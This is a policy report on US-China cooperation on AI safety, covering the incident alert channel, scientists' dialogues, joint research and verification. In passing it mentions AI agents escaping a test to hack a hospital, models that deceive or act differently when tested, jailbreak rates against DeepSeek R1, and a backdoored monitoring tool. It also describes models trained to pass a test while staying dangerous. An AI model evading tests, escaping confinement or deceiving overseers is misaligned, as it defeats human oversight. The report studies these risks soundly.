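The agreed channel is for one government to alert the other to a serious AI incident. Suppose that AI agents from an American company escape during a test and break into a Chinese hospital network. Officials in Beijing must judge whether this was an accident or an attack. With invented numbers, let them start with a 30% suspicion that it was deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning before the Chinese noticed in 60% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, since an early warning would spoil an attack. If such a warning arrives, the suspicion falls to:

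(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.03 / 0.45 ≈ 7%

If the Chinese discover the break-in first, the suspicion rises instead:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 49%

A message sent after the discovery would change little, because an attacker would also claim it was an accident. The channel therefore reassures governments only if warnings come early. Once it exists, silence looks more suspicious than before, so governments that set up the channel and then neglect it could be worse off than if they had never promised to use it.

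Early warnings require an agreed threshold, people on duty on both sides and companies that tell their governments quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that none of this was public by 17 November. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Companies run the models and will usually learn of an accident first, but the proposed arrangement does not include them, as Lim and Kok note.

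Earlier hotlines between the two countries are a poor precedent. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023 China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the equipment probably worked, but the Chinese side did not want to talk.

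### What each side expected from November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue, in a speech in New York. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep the technology subject to human judgement. He said the dialogue was meant to manage shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

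This was the closest that either government had come to proposing technical cooperation on AI safety. The Trump administration had already set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release, which it could describe to China. But sharing testing methods would involve much less cooperation than testing models jointly. Bessent was also stating an American expectation, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. How much an exchange would reveal depends on which tests the two sides discuss.

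In October, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian reported in *What will the US and China discuss in November?* (2026) that the two countries had been short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. It suggested that they agree on how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control, and decide which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what should follow if a government failed to report one. It also suggested bringing more countries into the discussion.

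The two lists overlap on incident reporting, where the Chinese proposal is more demanding because it includes some penalty for failing to report. Grading risks would also fit well with Bessent's exchange on testing, since a test needs an agreed definition of failure. The third Chinese topic was always likely to meet American resistance.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, pointed out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would go well beyond Bessent's proposal, because comparing tests does not require anyone to run them.

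### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said AI should not be able to take major military actions on its own.

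This would be a wider promise than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also less certain. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the account contains nothing about military decisions. The leaders may have agreed in conversation without settling any wording, but neither Chinese nor American generals could yet look up what the promise requires. Bessent gave two versions in one interview, the first covering any military decision and the second only major operations. Under the second, a drone that chose and attacked a single target might be allowed.

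Xi also called for more communication and coordination between the two countries on AI safety. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's position is compatible with a dialogue between the two governments, which need not produce any rules, but it leaves little room for China's wish to involve other countries.

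Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes new friction over chips despite the leaders' warm words. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the US had also added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist.

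Bessent saw no contradiction. He argued that the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He also argued that the promise on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. The 1972 science agreement with the Soviet Union is a precedent, since it ran alongside American export controls.

### Whether the November exchange took place

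Neither government appears to have announced that the working-level exchange due in November took place, and no list of participants seems to have been published. The exchange had no public date on 17 November, and a week later Abiri still described it as due that month. The officials may have met without publicity, since the September exchange was part of a round of trade talks and the Chinese government described it only afterwards. Bessent had also said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have discussed AI there. Neither has said that they exchanged testing practices.

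Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up much of that meeting, because the two governments have not yet completed a set of tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Coordination without joint work

Everything the two governments have agreed on AI so far is coordination at most.

| Step | What it committed them to | Kind of cooperation |
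|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond the meeting | Exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Coordination |
| Beijing, May 2026 | At most, further talks | Exchange of views |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Another exchange in November | Coordination |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Setting up a way to send warnings | Coordination, with some joint work if they build it |
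| Testing practices, November 2026 | Nothing yet, as only the American side has announced it | Coordination if it happens |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Human involvement, by the American account | Coordination |

The incident channel is the closest to collaboration. For it to work, officials from both countries would have to write common procedures and ideally rehearse them, which would be joint work, though not research. The other items let each government act separately and judge its own compliance.

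### Are the talks worth having?

Former American officials have defended the talks mainly as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that Washington learns from dialogue where Chinese AI is going, what has worked and what has failed. Without it, she said, the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. China can benefit from the talks in the same way. Chu's argument is a good one for American sceptics, but it would give a Chinese official who read it a reason to say less at the next meeting.

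Others expect the talks to reassure. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the two countries can have an incident channel without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that both are vulnerable. Named contacts and emergency procedures could then help them establish facts early in a crisis. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but also unnecessary. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), she says that Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries, which they then did.

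The record of the past three years supports the charge that the talks are empty. The German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation that favours building such channels, wrote just before the September summit that recent engagement had produced "little other than frustration". Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the incident channel would be easy to achieve but doubts that the two countries will use it well, and expects it to do little to reduce competition. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough from the summit but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research organisation, who saw an effort to make relations more durable through regular work between officials. That effort depends on the officials meeting, so the lack of news from November matters.

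There is less evidence that the talks help China. Neither the dialogue nor the channel regulates AI, so Trump's warning that regulation would let China overtake the United States does not apply to them. A stronger argument is that Beijing will use the talks to press for weaker chip controls. It complained about American restrictions in Geneva, and Xi's remark about not guarding against each other suggests the same aim. This has not worked so far, as the United States tightened the controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. In early September, it had also accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, or training one model on another's output. China rejected that charge as groundless.

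China suspects that American concern about AI safety is partly a way to keep it behind. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for keeping the chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. If each side believes the other wants talks out of weakness or as a trick, an offer to exchange testing practices will not change its mind until one side shares a useful test.

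## Contact between American and Chinese AI safety researchers

American and Chinese researchers have worked together on AI safety for years without an accord between their governments. They write papers together, meet at unofficial dialogues and run similar tests on some of the same models.

### Joint papers

China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and remained so through 2022, according to Bucknall and colleagues. American researchers wrote a large majority of their AI safety papers without any foreign partner. The figures stop at 2022 because the data for the next two years were incomplete. Adding up the countries' shares overstates how many papers had a foreign author, because a paper with both British and Chinese coauthors was counted once for each country.

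Nobody seems to have published a newer count for AI safety. For the related field of bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds 389 papers with American authors. British researchers worked on 29 of them, Canadians on 17, Germans on 14 and Chinese on 13, or about 3%. Research on bias often concerns one country's laws and customs, so China's lower rank there does not show that it has lost first place among American researchers' foreign partners in safety. In AI research generally, Chinese and American co-authors are still the most common international pairing, accounting for about 12.4% of international collaborations, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

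When American and Chinese researchers write a paper together, they collaborate more than their governments have on AI. But a joint paper involves only a few people, who usually choose a subject they can publish freely. If a professor in California and a former student in Beijing improve a testing method, everyone can use it. Neither government has committed itself to anything, though, or learned what the other country's companies keep secret.

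### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which follow the Pugwash model of private discussion among eminent scientists. Four computer scientists convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the series. Each meeting has ended with a public statement.

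| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent safety research in the same proportion |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
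| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies, evidence of safety from developers, and money for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, limits that an international body could verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using AI |

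*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, includes the request for a third of research budgets to go to safety. Neither government has adopted that target or the bans proposed in Beijing. Sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the signatories in Shanghai warned that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control.

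The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, printed it in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, people with minimal resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities. They wanted governments and developers to agree on how dangerous a model must be before it requires testing and a delayed release, and to make those rules legally binding. They also asked governments to share signs of AI-enabled attacks and to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate this work.

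The first statements mainly asked governments to restrain their own developers. The London signatories still wanted some restraint, but they justified it by the threat from terrorists and criminals. Both governments already want to stop these groups, which should make agreement easier. This justification also leaves out much of what the two governments fear from each other, such as military uses of AI.

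The Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. According to the organisers' account, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories in Shanghai included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute of a research academy under China's industry ministry. Executives from the Chinese companies Zhipu and ByteDance had signed in Beijing. Most of the American signatories came from universities and research organisations, and one was a researcher at Anthropic.

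The scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after both meetings in China. The organisers say that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. During the Shanghai meeting, the city's Communist Party secretary met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other conference guests, TMTPost reported. The organisers describe no similar session with American officials, so the dialogues have probably done more to help foreign scientists reach Chinese officials than to help Chinese scientists reach American ones.

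### Agreement on what to study

In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on which safety problems most need research. Bengio, Russell, Zhang and five other planners wrote a draft based on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

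The drafters also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning results that a developer would gain from sharing even with competitors. One example is a carefully defined threshold for how much risk is too much. They compared this sharing to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The comparison makes AI look somewhat better regulated than it is, because both aircraft makers answer to regulators who can ground an unsafe plane.

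A second meeting, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Chinese contributors in 2025 had come mostly from universities and research institutes, but in 2026 people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei took part alongside others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The new consensus added a fourth area of research, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because efforts at prevention had proved insufficient. A companion report draws on developers' practices to set out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

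That companion report is probably the most practical result of the Singapore meetings, since companies can apply it without waiting for new research. But the contributors spoke only for themselves, and no company took on an obligation. Government AI institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea took part in both years, as did the European Union's AI Office. Neither list of contributors includes a US federal agency.

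The International AI Safety Report has a firmer official basis. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned it as a regular review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, while the experts writing the report kept full control of its content (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Yao, Zhang and Yi Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were among the co-authors of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The contributors summarised existing research rather than running new experiments together.

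China backed the 2026 edition but the US government declined to, according to the commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised*. American scientists still helped write it, so Washington can use its findings. However, a Chinese official cannot assume that Washington accepts them.

These documents agree partly because many of the same people wrote them. Bengio helped found the dialogues and lead both Singapore meetings, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report. The Singapore drafters cite the paper by Bucknall and colleagues in their argument about mutual interest. Bengio co-wrote that paper, as did Saad Siddiqui, who works for the organisation that runs the dialogues. The argument may well be right, but it comes from one network rather than from several groups that reached it separately. That network also consists largely of people who already take extreme risks from AI seriously, so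 its agreement is weak evidence of what other AI researchers in either country think.

### A glossary and war games

The longest-running of these dialogues concerns AI in national security. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University have held it since October 2019, in third countries or online. The two sides had met 11 times by January 2025. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, leads the American team, and Fu Ying chaired the Tsinghua centre when the talks began. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) lists the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the private funders.

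Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025) records a public event at which participants in the dialogue described their methods. Before the first rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, thought these memos were among its most useful products. If American officers believe that the Chinese do not understand the dangers of military AI, they will expect China to deploy it without proper safeguards and will feel pressure to do the same. The memos showed each team that the other knew about the dangers, but not that either country's armed forces would act on that knowledge.

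The teams later played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios in which an AI accident could have happened to either country, so that players would not start by defending their own side. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Each side also proposed its own scenarios, which showed the other what it feared most.

A working group completed the glossary of AI terms, which was published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Chinese member of the group, said that discussing a phrase such as "meaningful human control" was useful even when the two sides defined it differently, because the discussion showed why they saw the risks differently. The Chinese participants in the dialogue were also more doubtful than the Americans that AI would soon, or ever, match the full range of human abilities.

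The joint glossary and games came closer to a shared experiment than anything else in these dialogues, but they tested people's reactions and vocabulary rather than AI systems. None of the dialogues appears to have led to a joint technical experiment.

Several other groups meet. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that American and Chinese AI experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. In October 2025, former officials and people from universities and industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. They reviewed both governments' recent actions and discussed semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

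### Testing models without an agreement

Some of the most useful contact requires no meeting. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and warning signs that several might deceive people strategically. Leading American developers had reached similar conclusions.

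Parallel work by American and Chinese researchers may have persuaded officials better than a joint project would have. Chinese officials who distrust American warnings about AI safety cannot easily dismiss the same findings from a Chinese state laboratory. American officials who think China cares only about censoring politically sensitive answers can read Chinese AI safety research on biological weapons and deception.

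The US government has also tested Chinese models, and found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When testers used standard tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, it gave harmful answers 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. The United States had a commercial interest in making a Chinese rival look unsafe, but anyone with suitable computers can check these results, because DeepSeek has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This also meant that the American testers did not need China's permission, whereas the American seismologists of 1986 needed the Soviet leadership's approval to set up their instruments.

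Separate tests are hard to compare, however. Suppose that an American team gets harmful answers from an open-weight model 60% of the time, and a Chinese team testing the same model gets them 30% of the time. The American questions may be more effective, or the American testers may be more skilful. The teams can find out by exchanging questions. If the Americans also get 30% with the Chinese questions, and the Chinese get 60% with the American ones, the difference lies in the questions. The teams can do this without a treaty if both publish their tests in full. But publishing questions about making a pathogen could be dangerous, so the teams would need a private arrangement to exchange those.

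Open weights also don't give outsiders access to the models a company keeps private. At best, outsiders can send questions to such a model through the company's service, on the company's terms, and they cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. The 2026 Singapore Consensus notes that developers now rely on AI for much of their internal safety work, so outsiders cannot see some of the systems that matter most. Publishing a safety test also doesn't commit its authors to anything, and a company can publish a worrying result and release the model on the same day.

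Openness makes models easy to misuse as well as to test. The same contributors estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and a released model cannot be recalled. Both countries therefore have reason to study safeguards that survive retraining. According to the contributors, the most durable method so far is filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

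The Shanghai laboratory has since become more involved in international work. Two of its researchers contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025. In 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, sat on the steering committee, and four of his colleagues contributed. This work gave the laboratory regular contact with American developers, but the two sides still test their models separately.

### Whether governments listened

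Kahl, who led one of the teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and had every reason to be proud of the result, has suggested that it anticipated the Lima promise on human control of nuclear weapons. Experts on both sides had already found that they agreed on this. Only China's agreement was new, and it is unclear whether the dialogue helped to persuade Beijing. The Chinese team may have reported home that the Americans were serious, or it may have felt safe agreeing because it knew its government would accept the idea. The same doubt applies to the Soviet scientists who proposed the black boxes in 1962.

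The incident channel of September 2026 is a similar case. Four months earlier, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian (2026), a founding Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had called for better channels of communication about major AI incidents. Xiao also wanted the two countries to discuss safety testing, and Bessent said in November that he expected them to. But hotlines are an old idea, and the accidents of that summer gave both governments a strong reason to want one.

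Concern about losing control of AI has also reached China's leaders. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". The speech is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A year before Xi's speech, Zheng Nanning, a Chinese expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, the newsletter *Special Edition* reported. Chinese scientists could have brought this concern to their leaders without meeting any Americans, but the dialogues may have strengthened their case by showing that famous foreign scientists shared it.

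The failure of the official talks in Geneva is evidence that the unofficial dialogues had little influence on the two governments. When the governments met in May 2024, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had run for more than four years, and the International Dialogues had met twice. Helping the governments agree on an agenda should have been one of the dialogues' easiest tasks. Yet according to the Foreign Affairs article, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

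Hass has often heard officials doubt that people outside government can achieve much. R. David Edelman, another American participant, replied that officials don't have 100 hours to discuss one problem, and that experts can explore ideas that governments can still disown. That is a good reason to hold the talks, but deniability also makes their influence almost impossible to measure, because a government that adopts a deniable idea has little reason to say where it came from.

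The Chinese participants have less freedom to disagree with their government in public, and Xiao has acknowledged that new sanctions made the discussions harder. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, said that approval from China's top leaders matters a great deal if talks are to produce results. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges that would not require either country to accept limits, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He suggested starting with how to confine AI systems during tests and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

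## Which AI safety research could be shared, and what it would reveal

Sheehan's two topics would help any developer avoid accidents, but a description of how American laboratories confine their AI systems might also show a rival how to break in. The safety of an exchange depends on its subject and on exactly what the states share. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperating in different areas of AI safety research on this basis. They left the benefits for later work, so an area they consider low-risk is not necessarily worth an accord.

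### Four ways cooperation could go wrong

Joint safety research can speed up AI development everywhere. Software that makes safety experiments easier to run, for example, may also help developers build more powerful models. A government that wanted those gains for itself, or wanted AI to advance more slowly, would regret sharing the software.

Cooperation can also help a country's rival more than the country itself. Testers have to get a model to perform as well as it can, or they will underestimate how dangerous it is. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks. If a leading country shares its newest techniques of this kind, it may give its rival an easy improvement and get little back.

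A third danger is that the work exposes secrets unrelated to AI. To estimate whether an AI system could shut down a country's power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak, and few governments would tell a rival that.

Finally, cooperation may give a partner chances to do harm. An engineer who helps write a tool for monitoring AI training could hide a backdoor in it, so the tool reports a permitted training run when a forbidden one is under way. A partner could also misuse computers lent for safety experiments.

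One project can pose several of these risks. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, whose layers can pass their input directly to later ones. This made much deeper networks practical, and American companies used the idea as freely as Chinese ones. But Bucknall and colleagues also note that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry, and the laboratory's first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company.

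### How a safety method made models more useful

A capability externality is a gain in what an AI system can do that comes as a by-product of research meant to make it safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

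1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty if they differ too much from the answers it gave before.

Researchers developed training with human feedback partly because nobody could write down exactly what an AI system should do, though people could recognise good behaviour. But people prefer helpful answers as well as harmless ones, so the method also makes models more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which used the same method, came out later that year.

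RAND points out that RLHF can train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality. That is true, but by 2025 there was no secret left to protect, because Chinese researchers already knew the technique. On this point, Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on a safer form of RLHF by Dai and colleagues, who worked at Peking University.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to judge in advance. RAND reports that discoveries from interpretability research have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs that were no safer. Such designs are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls. Tests can also be repurposed. If a test automatically scores a model's attempts at a cyberattack, a developer can use the scores to train a model that is better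 at cyberattacks.

### How the research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against the four risks.

| Research area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
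| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and none is worse than moderate.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a rule for when a developer should stop. They are safe to discuss because drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know. For the same reason, they teach neither side much, and a government with bad intentions could sign most of them. A shared definition of an incident would still be valuable now, because the alert channel the two governments agreed to in September needs one. The main danger is that countries often push for standards that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples of this from telecommunications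 but consider them exceptions.

Verification research studies how to confirm a claim, for example that a training run used no more than a stated amount of computing power. Both sides know the claim beforehand, so they can design a check that reveals little except whether it is true. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Joint work is most useful for verification because neither side would trust a tool that the other had built alone, as the Americans and Soviets found when they measured each other's nuclear tests. To guard against backdoors, the partners could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws in it.

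Evaluations, or tests of what models can do, vary more in sensitivity than a single rating can show. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers requires no state secrets, but testing whether it could help build a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one. A precise score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target.

Infrastructure means the tools and computers that researchers use. Britain's AI institute has already published its testing software, Inspect, which reveals little that is secret. A shared computing centre is riskier because its machines could also train a harmful model. But if both countries ran the centre, each would be more likely to notice what the other was doing there.

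### Whether verification is as safe as it looks

Later work supports the low rating for verification research, at least in its mathematical forms. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) describes a system called FlashProve. A developer first commits to a particular model, in effect by sealing a fingerprint of it, and can then attach to an answer a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. This type of proof is designed to reveal nothing else. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. It released the tool as open source, so Chinese researchers can examine it without an accord.

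Proving which model produced an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as producing the answer, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is too much computation to prove every answer, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 10% to the total. If a developer had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 at random would expose it about 95% of the time, provided that the developer couldn't predict which answers inspectors would choose. The proofs would not show that the model is safe, or that the developer isn't training a more dangerous one elsewhere.

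Detecting hidden training is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal methods were not yet technically feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, could often take their place. Inspections could therefore allow an earlier treaty, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security systems. Verification can therefore be risky even when the research behind it is low-risk. Inspections also have to be more intrusive when that research is less advanced, which is a good reason to start it years before anyone needs a treaty.

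*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expresses hope that AI will allow more remote, cryptographic monitoring than nuclear weapons did. Some of the most promising methods would build the monitoring into the chips, but developing them could require deep knowledge of American chip technology, which the US government guards more closely than almost anything else in AI.

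### What Anthropic kept back

A US example suggests that some safety evidence is more sensitive than these ratings imply. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the company provided, which included data on training (such as the computing power spent in each area), test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

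METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

Bucknall and colleagues mainly had tests of individual models in mind, whereas METR examined a whole research operation, so the case doesn't refute their rating. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and readers cannot judge whether it removed more than it needed to. Still, an American company that withholds such evidence from the public at home is very unlikely to send it to a Chinese ministry.

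The same investigation also showed how to share a conclusion without sharing all the evidence. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, then publicly questioned part of the company's assessment without revealing the secrets it had seen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

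Rivals could adapt this arrangement. American evaluators would examine American companies, Chinese evaluators would examine Chinese ones, and the two groups would exchange conclusions and descriptions of their methods. Each group would have to trust the other to report honestly, which would be difficult. They could build some trust by first testing the same public models and comparing their conclusions, since each side could then catch the other's mistakes.

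### One test, taken apart

Suppose that the United States and China agree on a common way to test whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons. Both governments fear terrorists with such weapons, so they have a real interest in common. They could share the procedure, the questions, the results or the model, and these differ greatly in what they reveal. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate these parts separately, but their reasoning suggests something like this:

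| What is shared | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Questions and marking scheme | Minimal | Moderate | High | High |
| Results, as pass or fail | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Results, with scores and full answers | Minimal | Moderate | High | High |
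| A closed model without its safeguards | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |

Researchers could recruit volunteers with some training in biology and randomly divide them into two groups, one that can use the model and one that can use only ordinary internet searches. Both groups would attempt harmless tasks that call for similar skills, and experts would mark the work without knowing who had the model. The two governments would agree beforehand on the number of volunteers and on how large an improvement counts as dangerous.

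If 10% of the volunteers succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the model seems to add 10 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, chance makes that figure uncertain, and the 95% range runs from about 0 to 20 points. If both countries run the same test on the same model and get similar results, combining the results narrows the range to 3 to 17 points. A common procedure would therefore give both countries better evidence without either discussing a pathogen. The remaining risk is that the threshold is set badly, for instance so high that no company's model ever fails.

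The questions are far more sensitive. A good set shows which steps would-be attackers find hardest, and the marking scheme contains the answers. A developer could also use the questions to train a model to refuse only those requests, so that it passes the test but remains dangerous. Instead, each country could write its own questions to a shared specification and exchange only harmless samples, much as American and Soviet engineers built different docking machinery to fit a shared design. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep the questions private during a test. In principle, these could also hide the model and release only a score, but each side would worry about who had built the hardware.

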